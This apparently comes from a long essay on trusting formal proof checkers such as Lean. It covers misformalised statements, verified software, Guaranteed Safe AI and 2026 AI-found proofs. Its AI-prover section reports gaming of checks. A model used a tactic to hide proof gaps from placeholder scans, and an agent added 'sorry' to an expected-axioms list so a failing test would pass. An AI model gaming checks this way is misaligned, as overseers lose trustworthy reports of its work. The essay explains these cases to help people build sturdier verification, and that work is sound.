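A second remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts an invalid proof. The most complete example is probably Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light. A proof in HOL4, another proof assistant, shows that every theorem Candle produces is true under the standard interpretation of the logic. CakeML, a compiler that also has a correctness proof, translates Candle into machine code, so the guarantee covers that code as well as the source. A user still has to trust HOL4, the processor and the set theory that gives the logic its interpretation.

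MetaRocq contains a formal description of Rocq's core logic, written in Rocq, and a checker proved to follow that description. The description leaves out some of Rocq's features, and the proof assumes that every computation in the logic eventually stops.

Carneiro's lean4lean has the same aim for Lean, but its correctness proof is unfinished. Lean's manual describes it as partially verified, and lists two other kernels that now come with Lean, con-leche and con-ron, as verified. These two fail to give a verdict more often than the official kernel does. In the Arena's tests, each gave no verdict on three of the invalid proofs and six of the 150 valid ones, so they may be unable to check an unusual proof.

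A correctness proof of this kind shows that a program matches a written description of the rules. If the description has a mistake, the program will reproduce it. For example, one circuit in Intel's Core i7 met a specification that was wrong. The description is usually much shorter than the program, so people have a better chance of spotting a mistake in it.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

People sometimes object that a proof assistant cannot be used to show its own reliability because of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931). By this theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms.

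Verified checkers still rest on assumptions about their logic. If every computation in Rocq's logic stops, then the logic has no proof of False. Proving within Rocq that they all stop would therefore also prove Rocq's consistency, which Rocq cannot do if it is consistent, so MetaRocq's proofs assume that they stop. Similarly, nobody can prove in Lean that Lean's full logic is consistent without adding stronger axioms.

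But Gödel's theorem does not rule out a proof in Lean that a program follows the rules of a logic, which is a separate question from whether those rules are consistent. All of the confirmed bugs from the summer of 2026 were departures from the rules or faults in the supporting software, and a suitable correctness proof could have exposed them.

In 2019 Carneiro proved that the logic of Lean 3, the version before the current one, is consistent if ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets is also consistent. Most mathematicians would be far more surprised by a contradiction in set theory than by another bug in a kernel. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that it is consistent.

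### Thompson's compiler

In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler altered to do two things. When it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it secretly added a way in for the attacker. When it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it added both alterations to the copy. The attacker could then delete both alterations from the source code, and each new compiler would still contain them.

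Reading a program's source code cannot establish what the compiled program does. A maliciously altered compiler could insert a soundness bug into a kernel even if the kernel's source code is correct, and a correctness proof about that source would not reveal the bug.

Thompson showed that such an attack is possible, but his argument is no evidence that it has happened to any proof checker. In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler worked out a test that can detect one. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If this second version is identical, bit by bit, to the suspect compiler, the suspect adds nothing that is missing from its source, unless someone has rigged the unrelated compiler in the same way.

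Checkers written in many languages make the attack even harder, because an attacker would have to alter several compilers and make each one recognise a kernel that may not have existed at the time. Candle's proof rules out this attack through its compiler, though an attack through the processor is still possible in principle.

### A smaller kernel

Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* criticizes the design of systems like Lean. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for data types and functions defined on them, and the Collatz bug was in the code for data types. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long and has no such rules. When a user defines a data type, software outside the kernel constructs it from simpler objects and proves the facts the user will need. An error in that software leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem.

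This approach is slower and less convenient. The kernel has to check every step of those constructions, and it cannot carry out a long computation in one go as Lean's can. Many mathematicians also find Lean's richer types better suited to modern mathematics. A more practical obstacle is that Mathlib exists only for Lean, and translating it would be an enormous job.

Even a short kernel depends on the system it runs on. In Milner's design, the programming language stops users from creating theorems without a proof, so the language has to be trusted along with the kernel. Adams planned to move HOL Zero to Standard ML because he considered that language fundamentally more secure.

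Lean's developers have been hardening its existing kernel. Since September, the kernel has also checked the rules it generates for each new data type, so it is more likely to reject a future mistake in generating them.

### Accidents and proofs optimised to pass

For decades, nearly all formal proofs came from people trying to prove something true. A soundness bug could mislead them only if they hit it by accident, and few did. Similarly, a flawed Pentium got only about one in nine billion random divisions wrong, but someone who knew which numbers to use could produce a wrong quotient every time.

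An AI system trained or instructed to get proofs accepted may try thousands of approaches and keep the one that passes. When the theorem is very hard or false, a flaw in the checker can be the easiest route to acceptance, and the search may find it without anyone intending to cheat. The old bug rates come from people who were not looking for flaws, so they are very weak evidence of how often such a search would succeed. They remain a fair guide for a mathematician who formalises a known theorem by hand.

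The same models also help make proof checkers more secure. People used AI to find and report the summer's bugs, and once a bug is fixed, nobody can exploit it in the updated software. Stored proofs can be rechecked with the improved kernels, which takes little effort compared with finding the proofs. Until someone does this, a proof's acceptance depends on the version that checked it, and even the newest version can have bugs that only an attacker knows about.

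Checkers that the prover has never seen offer some protection. In Superinteressante's interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that members of the Lean community ran OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. A prover can exploit a bug in a checker it has access to, by trial and error if necessary. It could get a false proof past an unknown checker only by luck or by exploiting a mistake that many programmers make.

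## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a bug-free proof checker checks only the formal statement it is given, which someone had to write. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A theorem that `mul x y` always equals `mul y x` shows that the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but only if `mul` means multiplication. If someone had mistakenly defined it as addition, the checker would still accept the proof. A formal statement that differs from the intended one is called a misformalisation.

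### Small slips that change a statement

Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked other Lean users about a 140-line file whose author claimed to have proved the Collatz conjecture. Six minutes later someone noticed that the formal statement did not exclude zero. A statement with this mistake might read:

```
theorem collatz (n : Nat) : ∃ k, step^[k] n = 1
```

Here "step" is one move of the procedure, and the line claims that some number k of moves takes n to 1. But Lean's natural numbers begin at 0. Zero is even and half of it is zero, so the procedure never leaves 0 and the statement is false. Anyone could disprove it in a few lines without learning anything about the conjecture. Adding the hypothesis 0 < n repairs it. (The file misled nobody for long, because it also contained 32 errors and had evidently never compiled.)

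Division by zero causes subtler trouble. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so 2/0 needs a value, and Mathlib sets it to 0. For similar reasons, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and the real square root of −1 is 0. These conventions can change the meaning of a formal statement, though they do no harm inside a proof, because theorems such as x/x = 1 explicitly require that x is not 0.

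In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate the claim that a non-empty set of n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. A mathematician takes "closed under inverses" to mean that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib assigns the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions in the translation but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for faithfulness.

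If nothing can satisfy a theorem's hypothesis, the theorem is true whatever it concludes. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found such a hypothesis in one problem in CombiBench, a set of test problems for AI provers. The problem concerned the smallest period of a sequence, and an early formal version required that no number smaller than that period also be a period. Every sequence matches itself when shifted by 0 places, so 0 counted as a smaller period. No sequence could meet the requirement, so a prover could derive any conclusion from the contradiction.

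A definition can also be slightly too narrow. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of formal statements run by Google DeepMind. The collection's contributors once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of x^i to be odd for every i. This excluded x² + x + 1, because its coefficient of x³ is 0, which is even. It excluded every other polynomial too, since all coefficients beyond a polynomial's degree are 0. Someone later changed the definition to check coefficients only up to the degree.

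### How often statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, also produced machine-checkable evidence of a fault, such as particular numbers that refute the statement. These totals are not an error rate, because several versions are copies of one another and half of the 398 cases came from a single benchmark that misused axioms. A cleaner figure comes from the largest benchmark, FormalMath, which had 141 proven faults in 5,560 problems, or about one for every forty. The true rate must be higher, since a program cannot detect a missing condition if the statement still makes sense without it.

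Faulty statements distort the scores of AI provers in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two AI provers had solved none of them, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Other statements were weaker than intended, and repairing those lowered the scores.

The Formal Conjectures collection has 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems. Its contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations. In nearly half of these, the person or program translating the source had misrepresented it, for example by dropping a hypothesis. About a third came from overlooking how Lean treats numbers and operations. In 39 cases, the original text was wrong or left something unstated.

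An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements from the collection, none of them open problems, found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed from the source in minor ways, four were impossible to prove and three were too weak. The sample included 43 test lemmas and other supporting statements, nearly all of which come with proofs, so the rate for research-level statements may well be higher. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another benchmark of research problems, used two AI reviewers to check each of its 200 formal statements. The reviewers sent 22 back for repair and afterwards still found problems in 61, all of which they considered minor.

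Translation by machine was much less reliable until recently. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 227 statements from university textbooks. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, could run its drafts through Lean and revise them. Its output compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. Human reviewers checked everything the judges had rejected and confirmed that about four-fifths of it was wrong.

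Access to Lean's error messages helped the agent write more translations that compiled, but it also led to many more plausible-looking mistakes. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. With error messages, it wrote 203, and the judges rejected 76. An agent that keeps rewriting a translation until it compiles can remove the errors by changing the meaning.

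Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, used as the judge, accepted 83 per cent of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced without tools, but 21 per cent of its own. A closer review classified only 4 of the 54 rejected translations as real errors, so most of the rejections were mistaken. The newer models' actual error rate is unknown, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

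### Proofs of an easier problem

When an AI system is reported to have solved an open problem, the formal statement is more likely to be wrong than these rates suggest. Discussing a benchmark of conjectures on integer sequences, Adamczewski (2026) points out in *OEIS Open* that faulty statements tend to be easier to settle. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 formal statements are faulty, and a prover settles half of the faulty ones but only 5 per cent of the others. Then 50 of the 95 statements it settles will be faulty.

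In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked the Lean forum whether the result was important. Kevin Buzzard answered that somebody who knew the problem should confirm the statement before people got excited. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis when he wrote the problem down, and that without it the answer follows from a known result.

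Ammanamanchi and colleagues count this case as a misformalisation, but *Formal Conjectures* gives a different account. Although the Lean statement mistakenly included an extra hypothesis, Aristotle's proof never used it. The formal version was therefore close enough to Erdős's wording, and the problem was that his wording did not express what he meant.

Problem 728 had a similar gap, and a reader can find the easy solution by hand. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. Both a and b must be larger than some fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. If a = n, both products are n! × b!, so the first divides the second, and any large enough b will do. The corrected statement adds an upper limit, so that a + b exceeds n by only about log n.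 With a = n, b would then have to be smaller than a multiple of log n and larger than a fixed fraction of n, which is impossible when n is large.

A word in a problem can have several meanings. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran an AI agent from Google DeepMind on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it settled nine. Two of the problems asked about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the proportion of numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. That proportion may not approach a limit, so mathematicians also use an upper and a lower density, which always exist. The agent first found proofs for the simplest reading. The team then changed the two statements to lower and upper density, and the agent solved those too.

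Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, later reviewed the nine results and found that the statements belong to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. One of the density problems has a third reading that is still open, and two of the other problems remain open because the agent had settled only some parts or a variant. Thomas Bloom runs the website that catalogues the Erdős problems, so he is well placed to judge. This doesn't make the proofs wrong, but a reader can conclude less from the headline number.

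The same agent also proved a version of a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list, about whether two families of functions on a group coincide. The formal statement used real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones, for which the question was harder. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample on a group with three elements, and the agent proved that it works. The mistake wasted some time but did no lasting harm, because Green was available to clarify the question.

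### How much there is to read

Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one line. A statement's meaning depends only on the definitions it uses, directly or through other definitions.

Conjectures about integer sequences are nearly as easy to state formally as Fermat's theorem. Adamczewski notes that they generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations, whereas statements in other fields rest on long chains of Mathlib definitions. Some fields need definitions that Mathlib does not yet include.

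In 1982 the mathematician Richard Hamilton proved a theorem about three-manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point. Suppose such a space is connected and closed (finite, with no boundary) and can be given a geometry with positive Ricci curvature, a kind of average curvature in each direction. Then it can also be given a geometry whose curvature is the same positive number everywhere. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) describes a formal proof whose source release contains 1,945,081 lines of Lean.

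The formal statement is short, but its main terms, such as admitsPositiveRicci and isClosedThreeManifold, depend on layers of definitions, including those of metrics, curvature and ways of differentiating on a curved space. The project wrote much of this material itself. If the definition of positive Ricci curvature had a mistake like the one about odd coefficients, so that no space satisfied it, the theorem would apply to nothing and still pass every check. Finding such a mistake takes someone who knows both differential geometry and Lean.

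A reader can still skip most of the code. Hamilton's proof uses an equation called the Ricci flow to change the geometry over time and gradually even it out, but the flow does not appear in the statement. Chow and colleagues expect AI systems to produce formal proofs far faster than people can read them, so they want people to focus on the definitions and statements and leave checking the proofs to the kernel.

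### Guarding against a wrong statement

One safeguard is to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof. The Formal Conjectures collection already contained the Jacobian conjecture when Levent Alpöge announced his counterexample, so people could check the counterexample against a formal statement written without it in mind. A formal proof later confirmed his solution of the Hopf problem, about the six-dimensional sphere, also using a statement written beforehand. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI used the collection's statement and changed only technical details such as notation.

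Such a reference also makes it obvious when someone has proved less. A package listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, formalises a short argument of Alpöge's about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The package uses only the standard axioms and has no "sorry". According to its notes, the result is weaker than the one in Lean's public benchmark, which requires at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above 0. The benchmark also limits the risk of misstating a problem, because its selection criteria favour problems that need at most a page or so of definitions beyond Mathlib's.

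Authors can also test a new definition by proving simple facts that ought to hold. An attempt to prove that x² + x + 1 has odd coefficients would have failed and exposed the faulty definition. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are such tests and basic facts. Tsoukalas and colleagues required their agent to prove that each formal definition of an integer sequence gave the right first few terms before it attempted a conjecture. These tests support the definitions but not the statement that uses them, and an author may not think to test the value 0.

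AI provers also help find errors in formal statements. Formal Conjectures regularly uses them to try to both prove and disprove its statements, and an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof usually means that the formal statement is wrong. Language models can compare a formal statement with its source. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the known errors, but only about a quarter of the problems it reported were real.

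A more demanding check is to have two people or systems formalise the same text separately and then prove in Lean that the versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted, and found proofs for 113. The other 70 pairs may differ in meaning, or their equivalence may have been too hard to prove. A proof of equivalence rules out mistakes that only one translator made. It would not have helped with Problem 124, because both translators would have copied Erdős's omission.

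Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, asks AI agents to restate each theorem in simpler terms and to prove that the original implies the restatement. Someone who reads only the restatement may then underestimate what the agents proved, but cannot overestimate it.

### What a verified program is proved to do

For software, the formal statement is a specification, which is usually longer than the statement of Fermat's theorem and has no textbook to check it against. Verification has nevertheless worked well where people have applied it. The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues used Coq to prove the correctness of CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. They proved that if CompCert compiles a program whose source has a well-defined meaning, the resulting machine instructions behave as the source prescribes. The theorem does not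 guarantee that the source does what its programmer wanted or that the program won't run out of memory.

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in all of them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, recounts that they found no errors in the verified optimisation stages of one of these compilers, CompCert. Its errors were in the front end, which nobody had verified.

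In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues completed the first version of a proof in Isabelle that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system), meet an abstract specification. Testing had found 16 defects, and the verification found another 144. Later work extended the guarantee to the compiled code on some processors and proved that programs running on seL4 cannot read or change each other's data without permission. These proofs assume that the hardware works and that some start-up and low-level code is correct. They don't cover timing leaks, where one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

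In 2026 a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, showed where such limits lie. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it isn't enough on its own, and lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format. A blogger removed the proofs and documentation and had an AI agent, Claude, attack the program. Claude ran more than 105 million tests in about 19 hours.

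No memory errors were found in the verified code of lean-zip, but two faults were found outside it. The first was in Lean's own supporting software, which sets aside 24 bytes of memory plus the size of the data. When a file's listed size was the largest possible, 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum overflowed to 23, and the program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into a tiny space. The second was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems at all. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. No proof was wrong in either case, but a user who had heard only that the program was "verified" would have been misled.

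Listing a theorem's assumptions helps people check whether it means what was intended. Avigad and colleagues verified part of the software that the company StarkWare uses to certify that a computation ran to completion. The software turns that claim into equations, and they proved that a solution to the equations implies that the computation did run to completion, apart from a negligible chance of error. Their proof covers the individual components but not the code that assembles them, so the theorem includes explicit assumptions about that code. An auditor can read these assumptions to see what still needs testing.

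In Hickey's project, one researcher directed AI agents that produced a compiler, a small operating program and a processor design in five weeks. The processor design was then sent for manufacture. Lean checked the generated design files against the specification. Other tools compared the later stages of the circuit with one another, and the physics of the chip remained a stated assumption. In the first submitted version, only 288 of the chip's 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs checked in Lean.

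### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose extending such guarantees to what AI systems do in the world. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. As with mathematical proofs, nobody would need to trust the AI system that proposed a plan.

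A proof that a delivery vehicle will never hit an obstacle might rely on a world model in which the vehicle reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more. At 7 metres per second, it travels at most 3.5 metres before braking and about 6.1 metres while braking, so it can safely approach at that speed if it sees every obstacle from 10 metres away. On wet leaves, the vehicle may brake only half as hard and need nearly 16 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply there because it assumes better grip.

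Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model and measurements behind it. Engineers can measure braking, but nobody has equations that predict how a person will respond to an argument or what a new molecule will do in the human body. The dangers that worry people most about advanced AI, such as manipulation or help with biological weapons, depend on these effects, and "harm" is itself hard to define.

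The Erdős problems also suggest that a system searching for any plan that provably satisfies a specification will tend to find plans that satisfy it only because it is too weak, since these are often the easiest. A mathematician who discovers this can correct the statement and try again, but if a plan has already been carried out, the correction may come too late.

Supporters of the framework reply that a world model can be incomplete and imprecise. It can allow a range of outcomes, such as any braking deceleration between 1 and 8 metres per second squared, and the proof holds as long as the real value stays within the range. However, a vehicle built for the worst case will have to drive very slowly. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller when they diverge. This works for a vehicle that can stop, but less well where no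 safe fallback exists. Supporters also propose starting with narrow uses, such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models.

These replies are convincing for machines in well-understood surroundings, but they don't answer Dickson's objection for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people. A range wide enough to include everything those people might do would rule out almost every action.

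Another approach is to prove things about the AI system's own inputs and outputs, which do have exact definitions. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for small neural networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that the networks' scores stay within set limits when another aircraft is far away and much slower. This is weaker than proving that the aircraft will not collide. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later showed that some verification methods ignore rounding errors, and they constructed inputs that violated guarantees those methods had certified.

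Since 2024 the British research agency ARIA has funded the wider idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme with Dalrymple as its first director. The verifier is the part of the framework that has gained most from recent progress, because AI systems now write formal proofs quickly and cheaply, as Hickey's five-week project illustrates. They can also draft world models and specifications, but a specification for a power grid has no original theorem to compare it with, so engineers have to judge it by testing it against the grid.

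## Accepting proofs found by AI

Number theorists already believed Fermat's Last Theorem when AI agents wrote a formal proof of it, so a fault in the checking would have misled almost no one about the theorem. In 2026, AI systems also began to produce claimed proofs of results that nobody had proved before. In some cases no expert had yet read the argument, so people had little besides the check to rely on.

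### Searching for a proof with a checker

A proof assistant can help find a proof as well as test one. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes one of the simplest ways to do this. A program gives a language model a Lean file with a formal statement and no proof. The model edits the file, and after each edit Lean returns error messages and the remaining goals. When the model submits a proof, a separate validator compares it with the original statement and rejects placeholders and extra axioms. After a rejection, a language model condenses the attempt into notes on what worked and what failed. The loop continues until the validator accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

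The loop produced one accepted proof after 1,123 rounds of notes. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it settled eight of 236 targets that the Formal Conjectures collection listed as open. It also found a short disproof of the collection's version of the Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians have known since the 2000s that the conjecture is true, but the disproof was valid because the collection's formal statement lacked a hypothesis.

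Some systems take only a score from the checker and ignore its error messages. In the one that Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, describe, a model proposes several plans and writes complete proofs for each. A plan's score is the share of its proofs that compile, plus a rating from a language model. To choose which plan to develop next, the program adds a bonus to each plan's average score:

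√2 × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried this plan, and N is the total number of tries across all plans. Suppose one plan averages 0.6 after ten tries and another averages 0.5 after two. Their bonuses are 0.70 and 1.58, so the program tries the second plan next. With 32 proof attempts per problem, the model solved 26 of 659 Putnam problems using this search and 18 without it.

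Developers also use the checker to train the model, either by adding each accepted proof to its training data or by using reinforcement learning to reward it for each acceptance. Neither method needs human-written proofs, so the training problems can far outnumber the theorems people have formalised. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system on about 80 million formal statements, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth.

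A model trained this way learns to get proofs accepted. This is the same as learning to prove theorems only if the acceptance test rejects every invalid proof.

### Compiled proofs that prove nothing

A Lean file still compiles when it contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, so *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished proofs, also checks that each attempt removes a placeholder. Many scoring programs only scan the text for the word. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model built for theorem proving, found a way past such scans. In Lean 4.9.0, a tactic called "apply?" could leave the same gap in a proof without reporting it and without the word appearing in the text.

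Bodla and Yang audited every compiled proof by listing the axioms it relied on. When the model searched with 128 attempts per problem, 19 of its 44 compiled proofs relied on sorryAx, the axiom that "sorry" uses in place of a missing proof. Without the search, the audit removed eight proofs, though they do not claim that the search caused the difference.

The share is so high partly because the model was weak and the problems were hard, so there were few genuine proofs. That makes the share a poor guide to how often a current model's proofs fail. The mistake was to accept anything that compiled as a proof. The kernel was not at fault, since its record of axioms exposed the gaps.

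An agent can also weaken the test. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a case from 20 May 2026, during work on a theorem about interactive proofs with quantum provers. An automated test compared the axioms each main theorem depended on with a list of expected axioms. One theorem failed because a lemma still contained "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. An agent added "sorry" to the expected list during an automated repair session so that the test would pass. An audit found the change fourteen minutes later, and the next edit restored the list and completed the lemma's proof. The project recorded no other case like it, but anyone who relies on such a test should run it where the agent cannot edit it.

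### More zeros on the critical line

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line, called the critical line. Before August 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do. That month Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the full hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which tested formulas numerically and reviewed one another's work.

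Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof and wrote a shorter account of it, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Another Anthropic employee and Claude produced a Lean proof, which passed comparator, a tool that compares a proof's statement with a trusted one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that an independent proof later reached the same bounds by a different method. Even someone who distrusts proof assistants can therefore accept the result on ordinary grounds.

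### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in the flow becomes infinite in a finite time. The proof covers the version of the problem with a smooth outside force driving the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The formal statement came, with technical changes, from the Formal Conjectures collection, so its wording did not originate with the prover. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, said this one "has apparently been settled". Human reviewers had still not finished checking the 166-page paper at the end of September.

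That review matters because the paper and the Lean code contain different arguments. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how this can happen, using the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had confirmed that the theorem was true, but the written argument was still wrong.

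In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. The paper's proof sums terms that shrink like 1/k³, while the proof in the code uses terms that shrink like 1/k⁴. A bound on the fluid's pressure also has a different form and a substantially different proof in the code.

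Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. People can therefore rely on the theorem, but anyone who wants to use the paper's lemma in other work has to check it first.

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that a formal proof may give no confidence in the written one. This seems too strong when the two proofs share most of their structure, since a successful formalisation shows that the overall strategy can work. They also prove that no computer can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case, but this worst-case result has little bearing on a particular paper.

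### The October results in computer science

OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes. Many optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly, so programs look for answers that are close to the best. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than the standard methods is as hard as any problem in NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the proof had a Lean version, and that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

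On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The refutation is a faster algorithm. The claim about its speed needs a proof because it covers formulas of every length, and running the algorithm on examples would test only some of them.

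This proof also came with a Lean version. Lance Fortnow, one of the inventors of the sumcheck protocol, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, whose central algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October. These further proofs guard against a mistake that no kernel can detect, which is a formal statement that misstates the hypothesis. People who proved the result again from its ordinary definition would probably have noticed such a mistake. OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices, also from October, gained the same kind of support when others re-proved it.

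### The November results

The determinant of the matrix [[1, 2], [3, 4]] is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. Its permanent has a plus sign instead, which gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For an n × n matrix, both are sums of n! products, but the determinant has a well-known shortcut. Computer scientists had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has none, a conjecture written VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no method using only polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that both proofs have Lean versions.

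Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge had released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code with only a four-page note. Referees had no paper to read, so accepting the proof depended on checking the code, which volunteers began to do at once. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files, and two separately written checkers accepted the proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in about 3, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Another checker, lean4lean, stopped on five files that exceeded its limit on computing steps, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

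Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved correct. The soundness bugs of the summer justified these precautions.

The statement was easier to check than the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two comparison tools matched the theorem to the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also tested whether the result would yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would help expose a faulty definition. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof.

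Other researchers at Anthropic soon published the much shorter version of the proof, and Michael Rubinstein drafted an explanation for other mathematicians. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

### The 722 manuscripts

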